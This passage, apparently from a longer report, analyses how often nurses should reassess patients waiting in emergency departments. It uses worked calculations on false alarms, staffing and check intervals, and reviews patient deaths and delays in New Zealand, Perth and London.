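### The arithmetic of alarms

Suppose a hospital puts monitors on 1,000 waiting patients for three hours each, and 1% of them become seriously ill in that time. That rate is double the Australian count, to allow for patients whom nobody measured, but it may still be low for some groups. Among 50,645 emergency patients in *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older*, 2.4% died or went to intensive care within 24 hours, though that is a much longer period and the figure includes people who were very ill on arrival.

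Suppose also that the monitor gives an alarm for 90% of the patients who become seriously ill and a false alarm for 10% of the rest. It then gives an alarm for nine of the ten patients who become seriously ill and for 99 of the 990 who do not. A nurse gets 108 alarms, of which 9 (8.3%) are true.

In Edinburgh, staff spent a median of 15 minutes on each alarm. At that rate the 108 alarms take 27 hours of nursing time, or three hours for each sick patient found. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

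| Assumption changed | True alarms | False alarms | Share true | Nurse hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 99 | 8% | 27 |
| 5% of patients become seriously ill | 45 | 95 | 32% | 35 |
| 0.1% become seriously ill | about 1 | 100 | 1% | 25 |
| False alarms for only 2% of well patients | 9 | 20 | 31% | 7 |
| False alarms for 10% of well patients every hour | 9 | 297 | 3% | 77 |

The third row shows why a device that works on a ward of sick patients can be less useful in a waiting room. The monitor is just as accurate, but it has very few sick patients to detect and raises as many false alarms as before. The last row shows how a manufacturer's figures can be misread. A false-alarm rate of 10% could apply to a patient's whole wait or to each hour of it, and over three hours the hourly rate produces three times as many false alarms.

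The assumption that the monitor catches 90% is probably generous. The WARD-AMS protocol cites research in which 59.4% of hospital patients had at least one abnormal vital sign in the four hours before their heart or breathing stopped. A monitor would have had nothing to detect in the others. If it caught only six of the ten sick patients in the example, the share of true alarms would drop to 5.7%, and the other four would stay in the waiting room with monitors showing nothing wrong, as could easily happen to a patient with a torn aorta and steady readings.

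An 8% share of true alarms is low but may be good enough, because it exceeds the invented 2% threshold used earlier for chest pain. A 3% share would also exceed it, but a 1% share would not.

Even with its false alarms, monitoring could take less nursing time than ordinary rounds. Nurses in Edinburgh needed just under four minutes to take and record a set of readings. At that rate, checking 1,000 patients three times each would take about 188 hours, compared with 27 hours to answer alarms. A hospital that already carries out hourly checks could therefore save a lot of time by switching to monitoring. But the monitor measures only a few signs, while a nurse on a round can also notice that someone has turned grey or is in worse pain. Many departments don't manage hourly rounds, and for them the 27 hours would be extra work. The table also doesn't account for the possibility that a tired nurse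 may respond more slowly after eleven false alarms in a row.

### Crowding, long waits and deaths

Studies of crowding report much larger numbers. In September 2026 Ryan McHenry, an emergency doctor at the University of Glasgow, presented a study of more than 19,000 adult patients at 134 emergency departments in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, using data from two weeks in March 2025. The chance of dying in the next 28 days rose by 1% for every 10% rise in occupancy, according to Hits Radio's *Overcrowding in A&E's ‘increases risk of death’*. The average department was at 175% occupancy, or seven patients for every four spaces, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Overcrowding in A&E linked to 'hundreds of deaths' every week, study finds* (2026). If the 1% is a proportional rise, going from a full department to one at 175% would raise a 5% risk of death to about 5.4%. Although this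 change is small for one patient, its effect across a country is large, and press reports linked overcrowding to hundreds of deaths a week.

This figure can include patients who never got worse in a waiting room, so it doesn't mean that hundreds of people a week deteriorate there. Suppose a man arrives on a crowded day, sees a doctor within ten minutes and then lies on a trolley for 14 hours because the wards are full. He gets his antibiotics late and dies on day 20. His death adds to the link between crowding and mortality, even though he was never in the waiting room. Ruth did get worse in a waiting room, so a count of waiting-room deteriorations should include her, but if she recovers, she adds nothing to the deaths. The two measures overlap only in patients who get worse while they wait and then die within the study period. McHenry described the link as one for patients admitted to hospital,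 so it also leaves out anyone who went home and died there.

Crowding and deaths can also rise together for reasons unrelated to waiting. A bad flu week, for example, fills the department and brings in sicker patients. Researchers can adjust for age and diagnosis, but a recorded diagnosis does not show how ill the patient looked.

Some studies measure crowding across a whole hospital or department rather than for each patient. *Clinical and Operational Effects of Emergency Department Crowding*, a systematic review from January 2026, includes a study of almost a million admissions to 187 Californian hospitals. That study measured crowding by how many hours a hospital turned ambulances away, and the odds of death were 5% higher on days when that number was high. It counted every patient admitted on such a day as exposed to crowding, including those who did not have to wait. A Finnish study,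 *Emergency department crowding increases 10-day mortality for non-critical patients* (Eidstø, Ylä-Mattila and colleagues, 2023), excluded the critically ill, so its patients were more like those in waiting rooms. It too measured how full the department was and who later died, so it does not show where in the hospital things went wrong.

The best-known British figures on long waits mostly concern time after the waiting room. There is one excess death for every 72 patients who wait 8 to 12 hours before admission, according to the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *New study on ‘endemic and harmful’ corridor care*. In June 2026 the college put the deaths linked to long waits at 305 a week, an estimate based on a statistical link, not a count of cases. Those 8 to 12 hours run until the patient gets a bed, so they include the examination, the tests and the hours on a trolley afterwards. Dodge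 and Patel summarise a study of that last stage, covering 173,168 American patients who had already seen a doctor and spent 4 to 48 hours in the emergency department waiting for a ward bed. They report that each extra hour was associated with a higher risk of early deterioration.

Font-Cabrera, Adamuz and colleagues (2025), in *Degree of Compliance of Hospital Emergency Departments With the Recommended Standards*, analysed 2,282,555 patients at eight public hospitals in Catalonia from 2018 to 2021. Their summary links longer waits at triage levels 3, 4 and 5, where people usually sit and wait, to a higher risk of death. But the detailed results by outcome are for total time in the department, not for time in the waiting room alone. At level 3 in 2021, patients who died had typically been there for 16 hours, compared with 14 hours for those admitted to a ward and 5 hours for those who went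 home. This suggests that the sickest people stay longest because they need the most care and then a bed. The typical level 3 patient that year waited only 32 minutes between triage and the start of care.

Font-Cabrera and colleagues say that their design cannot establish cause. Their regression models estimate length of stay, not the risk of death. To link the deaths to the waiting room, they would have to compare equally ill patients who lived and who died by the length of that first half-hour wait, which stretched to three hours for the tenth of level 3 patients who waited longest.

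## The Canadian reassessment timetable and New Zealand's move towards national rules

The Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale, the five-level scale that most of the country's hospitals use, includes a timetable for checking emergency department patients during that first wait, with a separate interval for each level.

| Level | Target time to a doctor | Share of patients who should meet the target | Nurse reassessment while waiting |
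|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immediate | 98% | Continuous nursing care |
| 2 | 15 minutes | 95% | Every 15 minutes |
| 3 | 30 minutes | 90% | Every 30 minutes |
| 4 | 60 minutes | 85% | Every 60 minutes |
| 5 | 120 minutes | 80% | Every 120 minutes |

The scale's first guidelines, which Robert Beveridge and colleagues published in 1999, focused on how soon patients should see a doctor. They presented the times as ideals and accepted that some patients would wait longer. Crowded departments then routinely missed the targets, which gave nurses no guidance on what to do for patients still waiting. Revisions from 2004 onwards, by Michael Murray, Michael Bullard and their colleagues, put more weight on the reassessment times in the last column. A triage nurse can usually check on a patient even when no doctor is available.

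The reassessment intervals are the same as the target times for seeing a doctor, so a level 3 patient who is seen on time never comes due for a check. The timetable matters only when the department is running late. Ruth, at level 4, would have been due her first check at 7.10, ten minutes before she got it.

The other main scales have looser rules for reassessment. The Australasian scale, which New Zealand also uses, calls for re-triage when a patient's condition changes or new information emerges, and leaves the timing of checks to hospitals. The hospital in Connell's audit chose hourly checks. At a Melbourne hospital group during the COVID-19 pandemic, the nurse covering the high-risk waiting room had to give priority to category 3 patients and to anyone who had waited past the limit for their category, according to Western Health's *COVID High Risk Waiting Room Nurse*. Nurses using the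 Manchester scale are expected to repeat triage during a long wait, but the scale has no fixed interval for each level. The Emergency Severity Index doesn't even set maximum waits, so each American hospital writes its own policy.

A hospital can also set the interval by the patient's latest readings. Auckland District Health Board's *Treatment protocols* (2022), for example, based the timing of repeat observations on the early warning score. This works well for someone whose score is already high, but badly for someone like Ruth, who scored 1 at triage. The Royal College of Physicians designed NEWS2 largely for wards, and recommends checking a patient who scores 1 every four to six hours. On that schedule, nobody would have taken Ruth's readings again until after ten o'clock.

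### How often nurses make the checks

Adherence to a timetable is the share of due checks that nurses make, and hospitals seldom measure it. Suppose 100 level 3 patients each wait two hours. Each is due three checks under the Canadian timetable before the doctor comes, or 300 in all. If a nurse checks everyone once, the hospital can truthfully report that it reassessed 100% of its waiting patients, although it made only a third of the due checks.

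Audits can fail to measure how often waiting patients are checked. Southern Health's *Triage Process Time Audit Criteria* (2024), a one-page checklist from a health region in Manitoba, includes an item on whether the triage nurse does a quick scan for patients in trouble every time the nurse enters the waiting area. The item sets no interval, so a nurse who never entered the waiting area would technically pass it.

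The largest count of repeat assessments comes from Spain, where Selva‐Medrano, Laredo‐Aguilera and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Nurse‐Led Triage in the Emergency Department*, analysed 493,211 visits to Albacete General Hospital between 2018 and 2023. They counted a re-evaluation whenever a visit had a second triage record. By this measure, 21.7% of patients at level 1 were re-evaluated, 18.6% at level 2, 17.2% at level 3 and 10.3% at level 4. These patients averaged between 1.1 and 1.3 re-evaluations at every level, so most had only one.

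The level 5 figure is unreliable because two of the study's tables contradict each other. One gives 13.9%, which is lower than the share at level 1. The other gives level 5 patients about five times the odds of re-evaluation that level 1 patients had, which would mean a share of nearly 60%.

These shares look low against the Canadian timetable. The average level 3 patient in Albacete waited 50 minutes between triage and the doctor's first entry in the record, long enough for one check to fall due. The average level 2 patient waited 44 minutes, long enough for two. Yet fewer than one in five patients at either level had a second triage record. The shares don't measure adherence, because Spain had not adopted the Canadian intervals and a nurse who looked at a patient and found no change may not have opened a new record. The doctor may also have arrived well before making the first entry. Selva‐Medrano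 and colleagues suspect this happened with the sickest patients. Only 14.7% of level 2 patients met the time target.

More importantly for planning a timetable, the same study found that nurses recorded a blood pressure at triage for 71.8% of level 3 patients but only 33.8% of level 4 patients. They recorded a pulse for 31.2% of level 4 patients. For most people at level 4, unlike Ruth, a second check would therefore have had no first reading to compare with.

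### Three nurses for thirty patients

Nurses may skip checks because they don't have enough time to follow the timetable. Level 3 patients need two checks an hour. If 30 of them are waiting and each check takes 3 minutes, the checks take 30 × 2 × 3 = 180 nurse-minutes an hour, which would occupy three nurses full-time. The nurses in the Edinburgh study took nearly four minutes to complete a set of readings, and at four minutes a check the hospital would need four nurses.

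A more typical mix of patients barely changes this. With 3 people at level 2, 15 at level 3, 10 at level 4 and 2 at level 5, the timetable requires 53 checks an hour, which take 159 minutes. The level 3 patients, who are half of the total, account for more than half of the work.

The workload also grows with the delay. Suppose 15 level 3 patients arrive every hour. If each waits an hour, about 15 are waiting at any time, and checking them takes one and a half nurses. A two-hour wait doubles this to 30 patients and three nurses. If the hospital takes the extra nurses from the treatment area, treatment will slow and the queue will lengthen, which creates more checks.

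### The best interval

A short calculation can balance the nursing time wasted by checking patients too often against the risk of missing deterioration by checking too rarely. Let c be the nurse-minutes that one check takes and τ the number of hours between checks, so that checking one patient takes c/τ nurse-minutes an hour. Let λ be the chance that a waiting patient worsens in any given hour, and let h be the harm from one hour of undetected deterioration, expressed in nurse-minutes so that it can be added to the checking time.

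A patient may worsen at any moment between two checks. On average that moment falls halfway, so the deterioration goes unnoticed for τ/2 hours and does hτ/2 of harm. It happens λ times an hour. The total hourly cost for each patient is therefore about

c/τ + λhτ/2.

As τ grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two slopes cancel out, at c/τ² = λh/2, which gives

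τ = √(2c/(λh)).

If c = 3, λ = 0.02 and h = 600, a patient has a 2% chance of worsening each hour, and an hour of unnoticed deterioration is as bad as losing ten hours of a nurse's time. The best interval is then √0.5 hours, or about 42 minutes.

| Interval | Cost of checking | Cost of undetected deterioration | Total per patient per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 12 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 30 minutes | 6 | 3 | 9 |
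| 42 minutes | 4.2 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| 60 minutes | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 120 minutes | 1.5 | 12 | 13.5 |

The exact interval hardly matters near the best value. Checks every 30 minutes and every 60 minutes do equally well overall, and both are only 6% worse than the optimum. On these numbers, a hospital that can spare only one and a half nurses for its 30 patients, rather than three, can reasonably check hourly. Checking every two hours is much worse.

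The Canadian timetable doubles the reassessment interval from each level to the next. Because of the square root in the same formula, a doubled interval is optimal only if λh falls to a quarter. For the whole timetable to be optimal, level 2 patients would therefore need 64 times the expected hourly harm of level 5 patients. That may be roughly true, but the intervals came from expert consensus, not measured rates. The 30-minute interval for level 3 is optimal if λ is 0.04 and the other numbers stay the same.

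Nobody knows λ well, because published rates of deterioration vary so much with the definition. A rate of 2% an hour comes to about 6% over three hours, six times the rate used in the earlier calculation about alarms. At that lower rate, the best interval would be 104 minutes. The value of h is a moral judgement as much as a measurement, and someone who set it four times as high would want a check every 21 minutes at the 2% rate. λ and h also have to refer to the same event. A hospital would check people far too often if it combined the frequency of one-point rises in an early warning score, which are common and mostly harmless, with the harm of a cardiac arrest, which is rare and catastrophic.

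### Where the formula fails

The calculation assumes that each minute a nurse spends on checks does the same harm to other patients, which isn't true on a bad night. If every nurse is already busy with someone very sick, a 3-minute check may do as much harm elsewhere as a 12-minute check would on a quiet evening, and the best interval doubles to 85 minutes. The calculation also assumes that harm builds up evenly. After a cardiac arrest, most of the harm comes within minutes, so no practical schedule of checks would be frequent enough, and a check can help only if it finds the patient before the collapse.

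Help may also not come when a nurse finds the problem, as with St-Georges in Laval. If a doctor takes another hour to reach each patient whose deterioration a nurse has found, the delay adds λh, or 12 nurse-minutes per patient per hour. This is more than the combined burden of checking and undetected deterioration at the best interval, and more frequent checks do not reduce the added burden.

The most serious problem is that checks miss some deteriorations. The effect on the best interval depends on why they miss them. Suppose each check independently has a 50% chance of catching a patient who has worsened. The average undetected time then rises from τ/2 to 3τ/2, and the best interval drops from 42 minutes to about 24, because a later check can catch what an earlier one missed.

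Now suppose that checks always catch half of the deteriorating patients and never catch the other half, whose readings stay normal. Only the first half can benefit from checks, so λ is effectively 0.01 and the best interval rises to 60 minutes. The first check still misses 50% of deteriorating patients, but it is now better to check less often and spend the time saved on a different kind of check.

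Suppose, as a rough estimate, that the patients whom the readings miss go undetected for two hours on average, until a doctor sees them. An hourly 3-minute check then comes to 6 nurse-minutes per patient per hour for the detectable half, and the undetectable half adds 12, for a total of 18. An hourly 6-minute check that includes questions about pain, and an ECG where one is due, might catch everybody, which would bring the total down to 12. No real check catches everybody, so this overstates the gain, but a hospital writing a reassessment rule should probably give more attention to what the nurse does at each check than to whether the interval is 30 minutes or 45.

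The formula also leaves out any patient whom the triage nurse ranked wrongly at the start.

### Four and a half hours in Wellington

A 55-year-old Māori man arrived at Wellington Regional Hospital at 12.23 am on 16 August 2023, and a nurse triaged him at 12.44. He had felt burning pain in the centre of his chest for three hours. The pain spread to his back and left shoulder, and Gaviscon, an antacid, had not eased it. He rated it 7 out of 10. He had a history of acid reflux and a family history of heart attacks. His blood pressure was high, but his other vital signs were normal. The nurse thought the pain probably did not come from his heart, did no ECG and put him in category 3, which meant a doctor should see him within 30 minutes.

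A doctor saw him at 5.14. The ECG then showed a major heart attack, and the cardiac team put in a stent to open the artery. This account comes from a decision by New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner, Morag McDowell, who investigates complaints about care. Health New Zealand, the national health service, accepted that he belonged in category 2, which has a 10-minute limit. McDowell found that Health New Zealand had breached his right to care of a reasonable standard. She acknowledged the risk of hindsight but concluded that his symptoms and history should have immediately raised suspicion of a heart problem.

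The department was at 200% occupancy that night and ten nurses short, and 20 patients needed to be seen within four hours. If all 20 had been at level 3, reassessing them on the Canadian timetable would have taken up two nurses.

Under that timetable a nurse would have checked him eight times before the doctor came, taking 24 minutes in total. The decision does not record whether anyone checked him. Eight sets of vital signs might have achieved little, because a raised blood pressure seldom adds to a NEWS2 score and his other readings had started out normal. A nurse who asked about the pain at 1.14 would have learned more, because by then it had lasted three and a half hours and an antacid had not relieved it. He still had not had an ECG, which would have taken perhaps ten minutes.

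A rule like Melbourne's for overdue patients would have picked him out at the same time. Staff would only have had to check the time, without noticing a change in him or doubting the first nurse's judgement. The rule's weakness is that many other patients were probably overdue on such a night too.

The limits for categories 2 and 3 differ by only 20 minutes, so the wrong category does not explain the whole delay. He would have seen a doctor four hours sooner if the department had kept to the limit for the category he was given. A correct ranking would probably have helped a lot too, since it would have moved him up a long queue and prompted an ECG. Either one alone might have been enough. An ECG rule protected heart attack patients from a low rank in the American departments that Sax and colleagues studied, but in Wellington the nurse's belief that the pain came from his stomach determined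 both his rank and whether he had an ECG.

In a separate decision, the Health and Disability Commissioner describes another long wait in category 3 at that hospital. A 64-year-old man with tetraplegia came in with a foot ulcer and low oxygen in March 2021. The department had no space, so he stayed in the waiting room in his wheelchair while his carer repeatedly asked for a bed.

### The remedies at Wellington

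Since 2023 the hospital has given its triage nurses more training on cardiac symptoms and introduced a waiting-room nurse. It also planned a hospital-wide escalation process for when the department is at critical capacity. McDowell recommended five follow-ups, including audits of the last 30 cardiac patients' triage scores and of waits against the Australasian limits, and a report on how well the waiting-room nurse role is working. None of the five requires the hospital to count how often nurses recheck waiting patients.

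An audit of 30 patients is also small. If nurses ranked 5% of cardiac patients wrongly, a sample of 30 would contain no errors about one time in five, and the hospital could easily conclude that it had solved the problem.

The staffing figures are less clear. The Commissioner's decision mentions a budget for 63.71 extra full-time posts and 43 people recruited by August 2025. *Antacid didn’t cut it* (2026), in the nurses' magazine Kaitiaki, reports that Health New Zealand told the magazine in July 2026 that 37 of 67 extra posts were in place, 18 recruits were preparing to start and 12 posts were unfilled. In May 2026, the nurses' union, the New Zealand Nurses Organisation (NZNO), put the remaining shortfall at 41 posts and said that occupancy had risen to 240%, in *Te Whatu Ora must reassure Wellington patients after triage error*. (Te Whatu Ora is Health New Zealand's Māori name.) The figures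 may differ partly because some count people hired and others count people working, and partly because some nurses joined and then left. By any of these counts, the department was still well short of its own target three years after the heart attack.

Health New Zealand told Kaitiaki that it doesn't use occupancy to measure how well an emergency department performs. That is reasonable, because a full department can still be safe. But to plan a reassessment round, a hospital needs to know how many people are waiting, because that number determines how many checks are due.

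### Nine hours at Waikato and the promised guidelines

On the night of Monday 29 June 2026, a man died after he was found unconscious in the waiting-room toilet of the emergency department at Waikato Hospital in Hamilton. The *New Zealand Herald* reported that he had waited nine hours, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Patient dies during nine-hour wait in emergency department* (2026). Health New Zealand began urgent reviews, and the health minister, Simeon Brown, said that the clinical review would be finished that week, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Waikato Hospital patient death sparks urgent Health NZ review after ED wait* (2026).

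If the nine-hour figure is right, the Canadian timetable would have required 17 checks before the end of the wait for a level 3 patient, 8 for level 4 and 4 for level 5. Whether any of them would have saved him depends on what killed him and whether he looked or felt ill beforehand. If he had been getting worse for hours, even a nurse checking every two hours might have noticed. If he collapsed without warning, he could have lain on the toilet floor for up to half an hour even with half-hourly checks, and longer if the nurse saw an empty chair and moved on.

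Health New Zealand released a summary of the rapid review on 9 July. In it, the agency promised national guidelines for monitoring and assessing emergency patients waiting for their first medical assessment, according to NZNO's *Te Whatu Ora must disclose staffing levels at time of tragic death*. New Zealand's triage scale leaves the timing of checks to each hospital, so a national rule would be a real change. The guidelines do not appear to have been published by early December 2026, and the union's account of the promise includes no interval for checks and no deadline.

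After an earlier death in Waikato, the Health and Disability Commissioner had recommended that the district health board consider something close to such a rule, a formal process for an emergency clinician to review a patient whenever a specialist team was going to be very late. Staff in that case had faced an overwhelming workload, and the right people had not received a raised result from a blood test for heart damage. The recommendation covered patients waiting for a specialist, but the idea extends easily to people waiting for any doctor.

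The union's main objection was that the summary did not reveal whether the department was short of staff that night. The union's chief executive, Paul Goulter, asked whether the man would have had his first medical assessment sooner with more staff. Health New Zealand regional director Cath Cronin had already declined to say whether the department was understaffed, according to NZNO. 1News' *When an overloaded ED gets it wrong, who should be accountable* (2026) reports that the union wants an independent inquiry and is campaigning for legally enforceable safe staffing levels.

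The union's question is fair, although it has an obvious interest in the answer being yes. More doctors and nurses shorten the wait, which no reassessment rule does. Without enough nurses to carry it out, a rule either isn't followed or takes nurses away from patients in treatment. But extra staff alone would not have made the Wellington nurse order an ECG. If the national guidelines set a 30-minute interval for category 3, a hospital with 30 such patients waiting will need three nurses each hour to reassess them. An hourly interval would need half as many.

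## Escalation by waiting-room nurses and families in New South Wales and Perth

A triage nurse with new arrivals at the desk often has no time to check on patients who are already waiting. In 2002 the government of New South Wales funded a separate post, the Clinical Initiatives Nurse, to look after patients waiting for a doctor after triage. The state's health ministry redefined the post in 2010 to concentrate on the waiting room, according to *Managing the wait* (2012). The ministry wanted these experienced nurses to explain the wait to patients, start tests or treatment, and follow up with them.

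According to NSW Health's patient leaflet *The Emergency Department Clinical Initiatives Nurse* (2010), the nurse gives basic first aid in the waiting room, and may take someone to a private area nearby to ask more questions or start tests, then send them back to wait. A nurse in this post might have taken blood and urine samples from Ruth at half past six, so that the doctor had some results an hour later. Written protocols set out what the nurse may start without a doctor. New South Wales now has 73 of them for adults and children, meant to make this care the same across the state, according to the NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation's *Emergency care assessment and treatment* (2024).

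No protocol lets the waiting-room nurse give a patient a bed or a doctor's time, so a nurse who finds someone getting worse has to escalate. At Sunshine Hospital in Melbourne, the waiting-room nurse reassesses patients in categories 3 to 5 at the same intervals as in the Canadian timetable and escalates to the triage staff, according to Western Health's *Roles and responsibilities SHED adult waiting room nurse*. That can add a step, because the triage nurse may then have to persuade a doctor, whereas Ruth's nurse went straight to the doctor in charge.

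### When the department is full

Hospitals most need a waiting-room nurse when they are crowded. WA Country Health Service's *Emergency Department Waiting Room Nurse Roles and Responsibilities*, a procedure for country hospitals in Western Australia, justifies the role by the risk to patients who must wait because the department is at or over capacity. But a crowded department is also short of nurses elsewhere. If a patient's heart stops in the treatment area, the waiting-room nurse is an obvious person to call on, because triage has already classed the patients in the waiting room as able to wait.

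Suppose the nurse spends two hours of an eight-hour shift helping with resuscitations. The hospital can say it had a waiting-room nurse for 75% of the shift. But if 50 people were waiting during those two hours and 20 during the other six, the nurse was present for only 120 of the 220 patient-hours of waiting, or 55%.

### Evidence for the role

Researchers have mostly studied waiting times and what nurses think of the role. *The clinical initiative nurse* (2005), an early evaluation, combined data from the emergency department's computer system with a survey. One observer later spent almost 66 hours watching eight waiting-room nurses in two departments, and concluded that they made patients safer mainly by reassessing them and detecting deterioration. The study describes the work well, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show how many patients would have come to harm without these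 nurses. A review of research from 2003 to 2014 on such roles in any country found only six papers.

Kelli Innes, who studied why Australian hospitals introduced waiting-room nurses, summarised earlier research in which nurses reported better care and outcomes, but patients' waits and total stays had not become shorter. According to the NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation's *Emergency department model of care*, a systematic review found that nurses could safely order X-rays for injured arms and legs, but that this did not shorten waits either, although total stays tended to be shorter.

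This is a fair criticism of the role as a way to shorten queues, which was one reason for introducing it, but it has little bearing on safety. If a nurse moves a deteriorating patient ahead of a stable one and each needs 20 minutes with the doctor, the deteriorating patient waits 20 minutes less and the stable one 20 minutes more. The average wait stays the same even if the swap saves a life.

American hospitals were trying something similar by 2007. *Improving patient safety in the ED waiting room* (Blank, Santoro, Maynard and colleagues, 2007) described a programme of periodic reassessment, meant to correct the triage of patients whose condition had changed and to reduce the number who left without being seen. A hospital can easily count departures, but it doesn't know how many patients got worse unnoticed. A fall in departures would therefore not show that the programme had corrected patients'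 triage, and the paper is weak evidence that reassessment works.

### Ninety-eight minutes in Perth

Aishwarya Aswath, aged seven, woke with a headache early on Friday 2 April 2021 and vomited four times that morning. On Saturday she was sore and weak. At 4.30 pm her mother noticed that Aishwarya's hands were very cold although her forehead was warm, and her parents drove her to Perth Children's Hospital. The deputy state coroner, Sarah Linton, described what followed in *Inquest into the Death of Aishwarya Aswath CHAVITTUPARA* (2023). HealthyWA's *Independent Inquiry into Perth Children’s Hospital* (2021) took most of the times below from silent camera footage.

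| Time (pm) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.33 | The family arrives. Triage takes two minutes, and the nurse takes no vital signs |
| 5.41 | Her mother goes to the waiting-room desk. A junior doctor looks at Aishwarya's eyes and leaves within about a minute |
| 5.42 | Her mother returns to the desk |
| 5.46 | Her mother goes to the desk a third time |
| 5.49 | A nurse and a student nurse arrive, and finish taking readings at 6.00 |
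| 6.39 | Her mother goes to the desk a fourth time |
| 6.45 | The nurse enters the readings in the record, hands over to a second nurse and goes on a break |
| 6.57 | Her mother goes to the desk a fifth time |
| 7.06 | The second nurse comes to Aishwarya |
| 7.09 | A consultant (senior doctor) sees her briefly |
| 7.11 | Her father carries her out of the waiting room |
| 7.18 | Staff move her to the resuscitation area |

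She died at 9.04 pm of sepsis from a streptococcal infection.

The triage nurse put Aishwarya in category 4, thinking she probably had a stomach virus. According to PM Lawyers' *Coroner delivers findings into the tragic death of Aishwarya* (2023), the nurse was alone at a desk behind windows and could not leave it to touch her. The firm lists three missed opportunities from the coroner's findings, the first of which was triage.

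The second came at 5.41, when her mother told a clerk about white patches in Aishwarya's eyes. The doctor came at once, which was unusual, but he had not seen the triage notes and assumed her eyes were the only complaint. He saw nothing worrying in them and went back to his other patients.

The coroner considered the third the most significant. After the mother's further visits to the desk, the waiting-room nurse agreed to see Aishwarya ahead of ten other patients. The New Daily's *Perth hospital’s inadequate staffing made girl’s sepsis death a certainty* (2023) reports that the nurse found her grunting in pain, with a raised temperature, pulse and breathing rate, which together met the hospital's documented threshold for further investigation. The nurse was relatively inexperienced and did not think of sepsis, planning instead to give fluids and ibuprofen and watch for improvement. Other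 duties, including a resuscitation, got in the way. The hospital counted its waiting-room nurse as part of the resuscitation team, and the waiting room was effectively unattended during resuscitations.

Linton found only a small possibility that urgent treatment soon after arrival would have saved Aishwarya. One expert witness, a paediatrician, thought the outcome would probably have been the same. She declined very fast, and the consultant who saw her at 7.09 found her far worse less than half an hour later. The case is therefore much better evidence of how escalation fails than of how many lives escalation could save.

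### From noticing to response

Four steps normally come between a change in a patient's condition and a change in their care: someone notices the change, someone records it, someone tells a person with the authority to act, and that person responds.

Aishwarya's parents noticed her deterioration early. The footage shows her mother rubbing her hands at 5.37. The nurse had abnormal readings by 6.00 but did not recognise what they meant.

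The readings went into the record 45 minutes after the nurse took them, so colleagues could not have spotted the problem from the notes during that time. According to Hawkesbury Gazette's *Staff failures in WA girl's hospital death*, the nurse also marked parental concern as "absent", believing that this item on the chart was only for children already admitted to the hospital. Marking it correctly would have raised Aishwarya's early warning score from 2 to 3, out of a possible 24. One more point seems unlikely to have changed much. The family's advocate, Suresh Rajan, argued that a parent's worry should count for more, and the inquiry agreed. The nurse also missed a separate prompt on the chart to consider sepsis when a child's temperature was abnormal.

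Telling senior staff was the step that failed for longest. Nobody asked a senior nurse or doctor to review the readings, and the consultant came 69 minutes after the nurse had finished taking them. The handover at 6.45 was a clear chance to ask for a review, but the second nurse heard only about the fluids and ibuprofen. The hospital's internal review found that staff had come to regard escalation as futile, and did not always call for help even when a senior nurse was available elsewhere in the hospital. Nurses who have called before and had no response can learn to stop calling, even when someone would have come.

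Response times depended on the hour. The first visit to the desk brought a doctor within about a minute, and the second and third brought a nurse within seven minutes. After the fourth, nobody came for 27 minutes. The Examiner's *Aishwarya report shows WA hospital strain* reports that a single nurse had to watch eight waiting-room cubicles for half an hour that evening. The state's premier said that the department had its full rostered staff. Linton accepted this as "technically" correct but found the roster itself inadequate.

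Two of Linton's five recommendations deal directly with the waiting room. One is that the hospital consider taking readings from every child with stomach symptoms at triage or within half an hour. The nurse finished taking Aishwarya's 25 minutes after triage, but only because her mother had kept going to the desk. The rule would help a child whose parents sit quietly, but it would not have helped Aishwarya, who needed someone to act on the first set of readings and take a second. The other recommendation, a resuscitation team whose nurses have no other patients, would probably have done more for her, because the waiting-room nurse could have stayed in the waiting room.

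### Norma Campbell at Whipps Cross

Norma Campbell, 59, arrived at Whipps Cross Hospital in east London at about noon on 13 January 2024 with clear signs of sepsis. Staff recognised it very early, unlike in Perth. Her heart stopped at about 9.52 pm in "majors", the area of the department for serious cases, and she died early the next morning. Coroner Nadia Persaud's report, *Norma Campbell* (2025), describes what happened in between.

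Campbell needed a place in the resuscitation area, but none was available. Her first intravenous antibiotic was about 30 minutes late, and another came two hours after a doctor prescribed it. Staff did not give fluids vigorously enough. Her lactate, which builds up in the blood when the body is under severe strain, was 7 (normal is below about 2), and staff did not monitor it or respond to it properly. They also did not check her or escalate her care as the National Early Warning Score required.

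The failures here came after the diagnosis, in monitoring, communication and response. The hospital had an early warning score with instructions, but relied on busy staff to follow them. The emergency department had no electronic system for observations, so a high score did not automatically reach a supervisor. The hospital's critical care outreach team, whose specialists go to deteriorating patients on the wards, did not come to the emergency department. Even if an alert had worked perfectly, the department was short of space and staff that day, with more than 25 patients in the corridors and several temporary doctors absent because of a pay dispute.

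Persaud concluded that care that followed the score and national guidelines would probably have prevented the death, and the inquest found that neglect had contributed to it. This is much stronger than Linton's "small possibility". Campbell was also in a treatment area, where a hospital can normally do more for a patient than in a waiting room. Persaud asked for several remedies, including continuous monitoring in majors while there are too few resuscitation beds.

 

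### A phone line for families

Perth Children's Hospital already had a system named CARE Call, for "Call and Respond Early", which let parents of admitted children seek help beyond the staff treating them if they thought their child was getting sicker or that nobody was listening. The hospital had not introduced it in the emergency department. After Aishwarya's death, Western Australia extended the system to emergency departments and wards across the state and renamed it Aishwarya's CARE Call. Some departments in Perth have wall phones that connect directly to the line, and Royal Perth Hospital offers leaflets in languages including Burmese, Cantonese and Vietnamese.

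The phone line lets a family skip the steps that failed in the waiting room. Suppose nurses notice 90% of deteriorating patients and report half of those to a senior colleague, who responds in time to 80% of the cases they hear about. Only 36% of deteriorating patients then get a timely response. If nurses noticed every deteriorating patient, this would rise to just 40%. If nurses still noticed 90%, but a phone line independently brought 60% of deteriorating patients to the same colleague's attention, the colleague would learn of 78% of them, and 62% would get a timely response.

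These figures are invented, and the 60% is generous because many families may not know about the line. The line also helps only when the senior colleague can respond in time. If that colleague is so overstretched that only 30% of cases get a timely response, the share of patients helped falls to 23%, and it could not rise above 30% even if every family called. A call on Campbell's behalf might have brought a doctor to her sooner, but it could not have added a resuscitation bed.

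### Whether insistence pays

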